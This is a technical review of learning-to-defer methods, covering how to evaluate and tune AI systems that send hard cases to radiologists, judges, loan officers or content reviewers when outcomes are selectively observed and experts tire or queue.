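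| Images | Number | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 760 (95%) | 744 (93%), not on record |
| Deferred | 200 | 120 (60%), not on record | 150 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 894 (89.4%) |

The rejector sends the easy images to the model and the hard ones to the radiologist, so comparing their observed accuracies overrates the model and underrates the radiologist. The hospital sees that the model is right on 95% of the images it keeps and the radiologist on 75% of the deferred images, and may conclude that it should stop deferring. Full automation would lower the number of images read correctly from 910 to 880, because the radiologist is 15 points more accurate than the model on the deferred images. The radiologist is also slightly more accurate overall.

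In practice, the cases a system defers can differ greatly from those it keeps. Pesenti and colleagues trained three standard methods on chest X-rays, of which about 3% showed a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). When the systems deferred a tenth of all images, that tenth included 38% to 48% of the images with a pneumothorax. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, a pneumothorax was roughly six to eight times as common among the deferred images as among those kept.

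### Using judges of different leniency

Some judges release many more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses these two facts to evaluate an algorithm on outcomes that no one would have seen if a strict judge had decided the cases.

Suppose the most lenient judge in a court handled 1,000 defendants and released 900. The court wants to know how an algorithm would do if it released 700 out of 1,000. Contraction takes the 900 whom the lenient judge released, ranks them by the algorithm's predicted risk and removes the 200 riskiest. The court knows what happened to the remaining 700. If 60 of them failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 6% of all 1,000 defendants. If a stricter judge released 700 out of 1,000 and 80 failed to return, the algorithm would have done better at the same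 release rate.

The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar defendants, which is why the random assignment matters. The method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. Even below that limit, the estimate may be inaccurate, because the algorithm might have released some of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed, and contraction replaces them with others. The estimate is therefore best when the algorithm and the lenient judge mostly agree about who is too risky to release. It also uses only one judge's cases, which may be few.

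A court could use contraction to decide whether a classifier should take over some of the cases that judges now handle. It does not work for cases that a classifier already handles alone, because it relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, and a single fixed classifier provides no such variation.

### Weighting the recorded cases

Inverse-propensity weighting uses each recorded case to represent similar cases that are missing. Each recorded case gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, which is the probability that a case of its kind was recorded.

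Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants. It approves 80% of the 800 with a steady income and 20% of the 200 with an irregular income.

| Income | Applicants | Loans | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 800 | 640 | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Irregular | 200 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 42 | | 90 |

The default rate on the loans is 42 / 680, or 6.2%. The weighted estimate for all the applicants is 90 / 1,000, or 9%. The same weights can correct a model's error rate by counting the model's mistakes instead of defaults.

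The correction needs two assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness: among applicants with the same recorded facts, the bank's choices are unrelated to who would repay. If loan officers noticed warning signs that aren't in the file, the refused applicants would have defaulted more often than the weights imply. The second is positivity: every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. If that chance is small, a single borrower can have a large effect on the estimate. One additional default raises it by 0.5 points if the borrower has an irregular income, but by only 0.125 points if the income is steady.

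Deferral systems usually violate positivity by design. A rejector with a fixed threshold defers every image that scores above it and none that score below, so the probability that a human reads a given image is either 1 or 0. Weighting the deferred images therefore cannot make them represent images that the system would never defer.

### Agreement among experts as a substitute for outcomes

Human decisions can violate positivity as well. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, weighting cannot help because there are no observed outcomes for those applicants to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for selection often fail for selective labels, even when the experts used no information missing from the data.

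Where experts almost always make the same choice, one proposed method adds artificial labels that match it. For example, loan applicants whom experts almost always refuse enter the training data as defaults, so the model learns what the experts already seem to know.

This requires the agreement to come from expertise. Loan officers may also agree because they share a prejudice or follow the same outdated rule, and the model would then learn the prejudice or the rule. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the artificial labels only for evaluation when nobody knows why the experts agree. A bank could, for example, check how often a model trained on real outcomes alone would approve people whom every officer refuses. This rate would show how many of the model's decisions rest on no recorded outcomes, though not whether the model or the officers are right.

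In learning to defer, these artificial labels have the same drawback as any labels the experts help set. If officers unanimously refuse 100 applicants and 60 of them would have defaulted, the officers were right in 60% of cases, but the artificial labels score them at 100%. A rejector trained on these labels would learn to defer exactly the cases in which nobody has checked the experts' decisions.

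### The causal effect of deferring

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats deferral like a medical treatment, with accuracy as the outcome to measure. Each case has two potential outcomes. T(1) is 1 if the human would be right and 0 otherwise, and T(0) is the same for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0), which is 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the model would be, and 0 otherwise. Normally only one of the two potential outcomes is recorded.

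The framework deals with missing decisions, but it assumes that the true label is available for every test case, so it would not help a court that lacks outcomes for jailed defendants.

If the hospital also runs the model on the deferred images and keeps its answers, it has both potential outcomes for those images. The average effect of deferral on them is the human's accuracy minus the model's. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, this is 75% − 60% = 15 points. Researchers more often report the system's accuracy minus the model's across all images, which is 91% − 88% = 3 points. This equals the 15 points multiplied by the share of images deferred, 20%, so a small gain in overall accuracy can come from a large effect on the cases a human sees.

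Even then, the hospital does not know how deferring the 800 kept images would have affected the results, because no human read them. It can tell whether it should have deferred fewer images, but not whether it should have deferred more.

Palomba and colleagues estimated these effects for seven deferral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones, and analysed the most accurate method on each dataset in detail. On both CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs, and a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the human was only 1.9 points more accurate than the model when the system deferred every case. When it deferred about a tenth of the cases, the human's advantage on those cases was 26.5 points for the photographs and 29.5 points for the tweets. The rejectors had therefore found cases where the human was much better, although overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The figure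 for the tweets is probably too high, because the people whose answers stood in for the expert's had also voted on the true labels.

On photographs of galaxies, deferring more than about 30% of the images lowered accuracy. The estimated effect on accuracy was 6.8 points when a fifth of the images were deferred and 9.6 points when a tenth were. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for these images, because neither effect was statistically significant. But their correction for hundreds of tests required a p-value below 0.000075, and missing such a strict threshold is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

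They also split the X-ray results by sex. For male patients, the effect of deferring rose to 26.2 points when the system deferred a fifth of the images. For female patients, the effect was positive but smaller, and not significantly different from zero. They infer that deferral benefits men and not women, but this inference needs a direct test of the difference between the two effects, because equal underlying effects can produce one significant estimate and one that isn't. Still, such a breakdown could reveal a harm to one group that is not visible in the overall accuracy.

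### The jump at the threshold

Sometimes each case has an answer from only the model or only the human. A company may refuse to give an outside auditor the model's answers on the deferred cases. Or a hospital where doctors used to read every image may want to know the effect of letting a model take over some of them, for which it now has no doctor's reading.

Palomba and colleagues then use a regression-discontinuity design, which psychologists introduced in 1960 to study how winning recognition in a scholarship competition affected students. Students who just missed the cutoff were presumably much like those who just passed it, so a sharp difference between the two groups probably came from the recognition.

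A rejector's threshold works the same way. The rejector scores each image and sends those above the threshold to the radiologist. Suppose the model is right on 78% of images just below the threshold and the radiologist is right on 84% of those just above. Images in the two groups should be about equally hard, so the difference of 6 percentage points estimates the radiologist's advantage on images at the threshold. In practice, the method fits a line to the results on each side, giving the nearest images the most weight, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

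The assumption is that each party's average accuracy changes smoothly with the score. It would fail if, say, the hospital had a separate rule that sent a particular kind of difficult image just over the threshold. Researchers can look for signs that the assumption is false, but they can't prove it. The framework also assumes that how one case is handled does not affect accuracy on another, but the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that the mix of deferred cases can change how well people judge them.

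The estimate is local because the model and the radiologist handle similar images only at the threshold. The model gives no answers far above it, and the radiologist gives none far below it. The jump therefore can't show how useful deferral is overall. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, the radiologist's advantage averages 15 points over the deferred images, but it could be close to zero on the images that only just qualified for deferral. If referrals are free and unlimited, a well-chosen threshold should produce a jump of zero.

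The jump is more useful for adjusting the threshold. If it is positive, deferring slightly more cases would raise accuracy, and if it is negative, deferring slightly fewer would. If each referral carries a fee, the threshold should be set so that the jump equals the fee.

The artificial data fit this account well. The system was most accurate when it deferred 50% to 60% of the cases, and at those rates the jump was not significantly different from zero. At 80%, the jump was −35.6 points, so the system should have left many of the deferred cases to the model. At 40%, the jump was 48.5 points, so the system should have deferred more.

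Most estimates on the real datasets were too imprecise to show an effect. Palomba and colleagues attribute this to small test sets and the small difference between human and model near the threshold. One clear exception was a hate speech detection system that deferred a tenth of the tweets, where the jump was 34.8 points. A hospital would probably need many thousands of images to tune a threshold this way.

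### Learning from humans who knew more than the records

Selective outcomes are harder to handle when the decision changes what happens, as a medical treatment does. Each record contains facts about the patient (x), the doctor's action (a) and the outcome that followed (y). It never contains the outcome of the other action, so the data have no true label for the best choice. If doctors also acted on unrecorded information, such as how frail a patient looked, there is hidden confounding, meaning that treated and untreated patients with the same x differ in ways that affect their outcomes.

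A deferral system is easier to evaluate than a system that decides every case. If it leaves a group of patients to the doctors, the patients' expected outcome is the average already in the records, which includes the benefit of everything the doctors knew. Confounding distorts only the estimates for patients whom the system would treat by its own rule.

Learning anything about those patients requires assuming a limit on the hidden confounding, usually written Λ. Among patients with the same file, hidden facts may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ, so Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If half of such patients receive the treatment and Λ = 2, a given patient's true chance of receiving it lies between one third and two thirds.

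Gao and Yin (2025) combine this limit with inverse-propensity weighting. In the example, a treated patient would normally get a weight of 2, but with Λ = 2 the correct weight could be from 1.5 to 3. Their method picks the deferral policy with the best worst-case result across all weights in such ranges. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, object that the method learns mainly from patients for whom the proposed action matches the recorded one, and that it can do badly when Λ is wrong.

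Other methods use Λ to calculate an interval for the average outcome of each action. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a patient whose outcome would be between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it, where higher is better. Three methods handle this patient differently.

The simplest rule defers whenever the interval for the treatment's effect includes zero, as in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) and *B-Learner* (2023). In this example, the effect could be anywhere from 8 − 15 = −7 to 18 − 5 = 13, so the system defers. This rule is a form of abstention because it ignores how good the doctor is.

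Ghoummaid and Shalit turn the intervals into costs for Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The cost of an action is the most the patient could lose by not getting the other one, which is 15 − 8 = 7 for treating and 18 − 5 = 13 for not treating. The cost of deferring is the lowest plausible outcome of the action the doctor rejected, minus the outcome on record. If the doctor treated the patient, the cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12 for an outcome of 17 and 5 − 9 = −4 for an outcome of 9, so deferring has the lowest cost in both cases.

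In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise these costs for depending so much on one noisy outcome. They build their training target from the intervals alone. The target for deferring is the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two intervals cover, or 7 / 13 = 0.54. The targets for the two actions come from the midpoints, 10 and 13. Their difference divided by the total length is 3 / 13 = 0.23, and a softmax over 0.23 and −0.23 gives 0.61 for treating and 0.39 for not treating.

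The system picks the highest of the three numbers, so if it learned these targets exactly, it would treat this patient. With two actions, one always has a target of at least 0.5, so the system defers only when the intervals overlap by more than half. This probably explains much of why it defers less than competing systems.

Leaving out the recorded outcome makes the target more stable but removes the direct evidence of whether the doctor chose well. An excellent doctor and a poor one could have records with the same intervals, and the system would then defer to both equally often. Noise in the outcomes, by contrast, averages out as the number of patients grows.

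Both papers tested their methods on artificial patients and on data from a trial of child care and home visits for premature infants, with simulated outcomes and one variable hidden from the models. On the artificial patients, Ghoummaid and Shalit's method did better than the simulated human at every value of Λ they tried, while Gao and Yin's did so only near the true value of Λ. On the infant data, the simulated expert was perfect for the 59% of cases in which the mother had worked during pregnancy, and Ghoummaid and Shalit's system did best when it deferred about 60% of cases. Li and colleagues report that their system achieved better outcomes than nearly all the other learned policies in both tests, and that it deferred less than a third as often as Ghoummaid and Shalit's on the infant data. Giving deferral more weight in training increased referrals but hardly changed the outcomes.

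All these results depend on simulation, because only a simulation supplies the outcome of the action that nobody took. Real records can't show the right value of Λ either. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest choosing Λ to produce a number of referrals that doctors can handle. This is practical, but Λ then reflects the doctors' workload instead of a belief about the confounding, and the intervals may no longer contain the truth. Their method also assumes that the same doctors will decide deferred cases as they did before the system was introduced, and it can't accommodate a new doctor whose decisions aren't in the records.

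### Randomising a small share of cases

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by sending a few randomly chosen cases to the party that wouldn't normally handle them. The hospital then knows the propensities exactly because it set them, and no hidden fact can influence a random draw.

Suppose the hospital in the table keeps 40,000 images a year from its radiologists but has them read a random 2% of these anyway. The 800 readings would measure the radiologists' accuracy on kept images, which is 93%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The model is 2 points more accurate, but the estimate of that difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points if the model's and radiologists' mistakes are independent, so a year of readings might not show which is more accurate. However, the sample would cover every kind of image the system keeps, unlike the jump at the threshold.

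If the radiologists' answers replaced the model's on these images, the audit would cause about 16 additional errors a year. The hospital could keep the model's reports and only record the radiologists' readings, but it would still have to act when a radiologist found a tumour the model had missed. It does not need to randomly assign deferred images to the model, because it can run the model on them without using its answers.

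Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) estimate how an abstaining classifier would have done on the cases it refused, provided that it abstains partly at random. Discussing this work, Palomba and colleagues call random deferral impractical, and even unethical. Their objection is strong if random deferral takes hard cases away from a doctor, but much weaker if it gives the doctor a few additional easy ones, where the main drawback is the time they take.

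The hospital could also randomly assign images to the model or the expert only when their scores are close to the threshold. The model and the expert are about equally likely to be right on these images, so random assignment reduces accuracy only slightly, and a wider band gives more data than the jump at the threshold alone. The results would still apply only to images within the band.

Another design has more than one person judge every case. Giacchetta and colleagues, who study when to show people supporting information, had at least two people judge each case, one with the information and one without. Every case then has a decision under both conditions, but the decisions come from different people, so the design measures the effect on an average person, not on a particular expert.

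Missing outcomes are hard to collect because doing so means changing decisions about real people. A bank can approve a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept the losses from defaults as the cost of the data. But a court can hardly use a lottery to release defendants it considers dangerous. Randomly assigning cases to judges is easier to accept, since many courts already do it, but it provides outcomes only for defendants whom at least one judge is willing to release.

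## Human accuracy that changes with time and workload

The methods described so far estimate how often a radiologist is right on a given kind of image and treat that number as fixed. But the same radiologist may do better at nine in the morning than at the end of a long shift. A system that uses only the average will then defer too much at some hours and too little at others.

### How much radiologists drift

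Some of the evidence appears to show large drifts in accuracy. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also looked at the 2,571 online workers who labelled photographs for CIFAR-10H, each labelling 200 in one session. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 points from the first half of the session to the second. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

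Eighteen workers are only 0.7% of the total, and chance probably accounts for a few of them. A worker with a constant accuracy of 90% would show a drop that large in a little under 1% of sessions. But chance can't explain the worst cases, such as a worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate.

In a study of routine clinical work, by contrast, overall accuracy rose as experts read more mammograms without a long break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Over 200 consecutive mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not fall significantly. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly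 because of fewer false alarms. In half of the trial, the two readers of each batch read it in opposite orders. Both showed the same trend, so easier cases at the end of a batch did not cause it.

The study does not rule out some loss of sensitivity. It estimates that every five additional mammograms multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower limit, the odds would fall by about 21% over 200 mammograms.

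Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million Norwegian screening readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* and found a small decline in performance. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, after 100 cases in a row the readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers and raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. Under the zero-one loss they improved by about one percentage point, but they got worse if a missed cancer counts as more than 50 false alarms.

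Time of day seems to matter little in at least one other clinical setting. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that the average suspicion score in 35,004 prostate scans, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.005 per hour, or about 0.05 over a ten-hour day.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues distrust laboratory studies of fatigue because participants know their decisions won't affect a patient. They attribute the English results to readers searching more briefly and becoming less willing to recall women as a session goes on, without losing the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. So expert accuracy changes over time, but the large drops appear in workshops and crowd work, while the change in screening is small and may be an improvement.

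### The optimal rule with a clock

If the expert's accuracy depends on the time t, for instance the position of a case in the working day, the optimal rule defers whenever

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

Only the left-hand side depends on t. Mou and colleagues assume that the patients and their images stay the same and only the expert changes.

Changes in an expert's accuracy over time matter for deferral only if they make the expert more accurate than the model at some times and less accurate at others. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of a certain kind of image in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, for an average of 80%, and the model is right on 82%. A system that uses only the radiologist's average never defers and scores 82%. A system that also uses the time of day defers only in the morning and scores 86%. If the model were right on 95% of these images, or on 60%, the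 time of day would not affect the decision, because either the model or the radiologist would be more accurate all day.

### A rejector that remembers recent answers

The simplest way to apply this rule is to give the system a separate deferral score for each time step. Mou and colleagues compare this with a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and keeps a summary of earlier ones. For each new image, the network receives the image's features, the summary, and whether the expert was right on the most recent case that could be checked.

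The training data include the expert's answer for every image, so the network receives feedback after each one on whether the expert was right. In use, the expert answers only the deferred images, and for the others the network keeps using the last result it received. Even for a deferred image, someone has to establish the correct answer before the expert's can be checked, and for an X-ray that could take weeks.

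The main test used CIFAR-10 and three of the CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy fell. For each worker, the researchers smoothed the 200 answers into a 50-step accuracy curve and simulated an expert whose accuracy followed that curve regardless of the image. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| System | Worker who collapsed late | Worker with a brief lapse | Worker with a milder decline |
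|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| One deferral score per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, feedback every ten steps | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Delaying or removing the feedback made almost no difference, which means that the network had mostly memorised the worker's schedule. A hospital would rarely know in advance that a radiologist will falter after the 120th image. The researchers also replayed the workers' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the system that ignores time, though the 0.8-point gain could be chance. The accuracy curves came from those same answers, so the replay can't show whether a worker would falter at the same point on another day.

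Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the schedule. When the expert's accuracy fell 15 points below the usual curve for five steps, feedback added 0.2 to 0.6 points during the dip. Memory can also hurt performance. In one test, sessions ran past the 50 steps used in training, and the third worker was 10 points less accurate than at step 50. The recurrent system then did 1.6 points worse than the one that ignores time.

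In a second test, on chest X-rays, drift based on data from real radiologists was too small to change the deferral decisions. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts differed more from the final reports as the day went on. They scaled it to cover the range of accuracy that individual radiologists had shown on different findings, from 69.5% to 88.5%. When this had no effect on deferral, they amplified the drift until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They compared the methods only under this exaggerated drift, and the time-aware systems clearly performed better. They describe the test as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

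### Noticing that the expert has recovered

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that learns only from deferred cases can keep underestimating an expert whose accuracy has recovered. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time and the radiologist's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% before lunch. The system records the mistakes and stops deferring. After lunch the radiologist's accuracy returns to 90%, but the system no longer defers any images, so it has no data that would reveal the recovery. The opposite error corrects itself, because a system that overestimates a tired radiologist keeps deferring and recording mistakes.

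The system can detect a recovery by exploring, which means deferring some cases mainly to learn the expert's current accuracy. Twenty test referrals would usually be enough to tell whether the radiologist is still at 70% or has recovered to 90%. If the radiologist were still at 70%, the referrals would add about three errors, whereas missing a recovery adds five errors for every hundred images.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* presents an algorithm that keeps learning during use, while the set of available experts changes, and that explores by sometimes choosing at random. On case t it follows its current best rule with probability 1 − γ_t and otherwise picks an option at random. In the version with the most general guarantee, γ_t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half, so the system picks at random on about 10% of cases around the thousandth and 1% around the millionth. The options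 include the labels as well as the experts, so a hospital using the algorithm as written would sometimes report a randomly chosen diagnosis. Choosing at random only among the experts would be easier to defend.

The algorithm corrects for seeing only the results of its own choices with inverse-propensity weights, as in the loan example.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total extra loss compared with the best single rule in hindsight. Under some technical assumptions, the expected regret after T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on it is ten times smaller with a thousand times as many cases. The rate improves to √T if one option dominates on every case, but this condition is very demanding. With 10,000 cases, the best option would need 99% of the combined scores of all the options, so the condition fails whenever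 the model and an expert are both likely to be right.

A low regret is also a weaker result than it sounds when experts' accuracy drifts, because the rule used for comparison is linear. That rule can take time as an input, so it can follow a steady decline, but it can't follow a dip and a recovery unless another input signals them. And because exploration fades, the system becomes slower to detect a change the longer it has been running.

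In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts each knew two of four topics and gradually switched to different topics. The system kept choosing experts who were accurate on the article being classified. About 6% of its choices were random.

The proof assumes that any changes in the experts' accuracy are fixed in advance and do not depend on what the system does. It therefore does not cover experts who get tired because the system sends them too many cases.

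### When each referral tires the expert

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model this kind of fatigue. Their simulated person's accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases the person has already judged in the session. It rises during a warm-up of a cases:

w(ρ) = w_0 + (w_peak − w_0) · (ρ / a)²

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve:

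w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − b)))

The person's accuracy starts at w_0, rises to w_peak and then falls towards w_base. The decline is half complete after b cases, and k sets how steep it is. With one set of values from the paper and a session of 200 cases, accuracy is 90% at the start, 100% after 10 cases, 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Each deferral adds one to ρ, and cases that the model handles add nothing, so deciding one case at a time is no longer optimal. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of being right on the first case they take and a 70% chance on the second. The model has a 90% chance of being right on today's first case and a 60% chance on the next. The ordinary rule defers both cases, because the person is more likely than the model to be right on each, for an expected 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 right answers. If the model handles the first case and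 the person takes only the second, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. A deferral rule should therefore count the accuracy that the person loses on later cases, and the size of that loss depends on which cases are still to come.

Zhang and colleagues therefore train the system on whole sessions with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and learns from the rewards that follow. The system takes the image and the person's workload so far as input, and receives a reward for each right answer. A penalty for deferring rises while the system defers more often than a target range allows, and another penalty rises while it defers too rarely, so training settles near the chosen coverage.

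Averaged over all levels of coverage, the system was 74.0% accurate on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 71.0% for the best competing method. On three other image collections, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The advantage seems to come from fatigue. When the researchers trained every method on the exact pattern of human accuracy it would face, the system led by 5.0 points with a person who tired quickly and by only 0.8 with one who stayed accurate.

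They also tried a curve from real radiologists on images of colon tissue, and their system again did best. The curve came from a 1997 study in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms.

These tests used only simulated people. Every case tired them equally, their errors did not depend on the image, and they never recovered during a session, so the system could not learn when to give someone a break. On the 100-class photographs, their accuracy fell towards 40% to 50%, far below anything in the screening data. Readers in England raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, and a system trained on the simulated decline could send similar readers fewer cases just as they were improving. A hospital would have to measure how its own readers' accuracy changes during a session before using the method.

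### Waiting in the expert's queue

A referral can also delay later cases, even if it doesn't tire the expert, because it takes up the expert's time. If a radiologist needs six minutes per image, each extra referral delays every image behind it by six minutes until the queue next empties. A fixed limit on each expert's workload caps the total amount of work but doesn't account for how long cases wait.

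*To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the optimal rule for a language model whose doubtful answers go to a queue of human experts. The system defers when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferring) / (cost of a wrong answer)

The marginal cost includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that the referral is expected to cause for everyone. In the paper's experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a referral costs 0.25, and each query in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a query in 35% of rounds. With these values, deferring is never worthwhile when an answer is at least 69% likely to be right, even if the queue is empty, and this threshold falls as the queue grows.

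The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level from the deferred queries alone. As with the recovering radiologist, an early wrong estimate can persist. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level because of early luck, it stops deferring those queries and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm avoids this by using the low end of a confidence interval for the model's accuracy, so it defers more while evidence is scarce. It also defers less readily when the queue is long.

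Its regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so quadrupling the queries roughly doubles it. If the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, so going from ten thousand to a hundred million roughly doubles it. The researchers prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

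Learning the accuracy mattered most where the model's confidence was unreliable. On medical exam questions, a small Qwen model generated 20 answers to each question and was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. Over 100,000 queries, a policy that treated such agreement as a reliable sign of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning version.

Content moderation has the same problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Delays in review can leave harmful posts up to do damage or keep harmless ones from their audience. Platforms commonly send posts to reviewers when a harmfulness score falls between two fixed thresholds, which overloads reviewers on busy days and wastes their time on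 quiet ones.

For each type of post, their rule takes the loss the platform should expect over the post's lifetime if it relies on the AI's decision, and multiplies it by a weight. The system sends the post for review only if this weighted loss is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. If the weighted loss is 10, for example, the post joins the queue when fewer than 10 similar posts are ahead of it. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

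Lykouris and Weng prove that the average regret of using only the AI, or of sending every post to people, can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so the bound only doubles when posts last four times as long. If the platform must also learn how harmful each type of post is, the added average regret shrinks as posts accumulate. To learn fast enough, the system sometimes sends a post for review because its label would improve later decisions. These posts go to the front of the review queue, but only one may wait at a time, which limits how much of the reviewers' time goes to learning.

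Both queue models account for the delay from waiting for a human reviewer, but they assume that the reviewer is always right. They also leave out the possibility that a reviewer starts to hurry when the queue is long.

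## Human accuracy that changes because of the deferral

Learning to defer assumes that people judge a case as accurately when the machine defers it to them as they would in ordinary work. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) models the expert's decision as m ~ P(m | x, y), which does not depend on the rejector r, and traces this formulation to Mozannar and Sontag.

A forecast of human accuracy can go wrong even if this assumption holds, because deferral may change how a radiologist judges a given image. For example, the radiologist may judge it differently knowing that a machine deferred it. Estimates from old records can't capture such a change. Deferred cases may also be harder than average, but a rejector that estimates accuracy case by case can allow for this, apart from the usual estimation error.

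### Deferred cases can be harder or easier

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) studied people with legal training who checked whether non-disclosure agreements supported, contradicted or did not mention particular claims. The researchers picked only claims that a language model had got wrong, and warned the participants about this. Over 73 answers, the participants' F1 score, which combines how often people give an answer wrongly with how often they miss it, was 34.2%. In a small earlier pilot without the model, all five participants correctly judged a claim about a short contract, and four of the five correctly judged one about a long contract.

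Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of the answers and changed the label for 11, which raised the participants' F1 score on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. The higher score probably overstates the participants' accuracy, since the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. But wrong labels are more common among a model's apparent mistakes than in the data as a whole. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong and that the model is truly right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model then disagrees with the label on 14% of cases, and the label is wrong in about a third of these. A person who is also truly right 90% of the time, and errs independently, would match the label on only 64% of the cases where the model disagrees with it.

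The study can't show whether the warning affected the participants, because nobody judged the same claims without it. Deferral still looked worthwhile, because a perfect rejector would send people only the 11.3% of test claims that the model got wrong, cutting their reading time from an estimated 123 hours to 14. But the best rejector the researchers trained found only 30% of the model's mistakes.

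A rejector that learns where people do well can instead make their work easier. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) asked 196 online participants to each sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes. The rejector compared the model's confidence with a prediction of human accuracy. People were right on 84.5% of the photographs it deferred, while a group given random photographs was right on 67.1%. The model would have been right on 60% of the deferred photographs. The people and the model together reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the rejector deferred about 17% of the photographs.

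The people with deferred photographs were also more satisfied with the work (3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.35 in the random group) and more confident in their own ability. Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence helped raise accuracy. The evidence for that is weak, because participants rated their confidence after the task, and anyone who gets easier photographs will probably both score higher and feel more capable. Even in the researchers' own analysis, confidence explains only about a seventh of the gain in accuracy.

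### Telling people that the machine has deferred

To test whether deferral changes a person's judgment, researchers need answers to the same cases under different conditions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each of 198 online participants looked at 80 photographs that a model had deferred and decided whether each one contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is far away or camouflaged. The researchers showed one of four messages with each photograph and varied which photographs got which message.

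| Message | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the model |
| Deferral only | That the model had deferred |
| Answer only | Whether the model predicted an animal |
| Both | That the model had deferred, and its prediction |

When people saw no message, they were right 58.4% of the time. Volunteers had scored about 96% on a broader sample from the same project, so the deferred photographs were hard. Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing them its answer, raised accuracy to 61.9%. Overall, accuracy was 3 points higher when people knew about the deferral and 2.4 points lower when they saw the model's answer.

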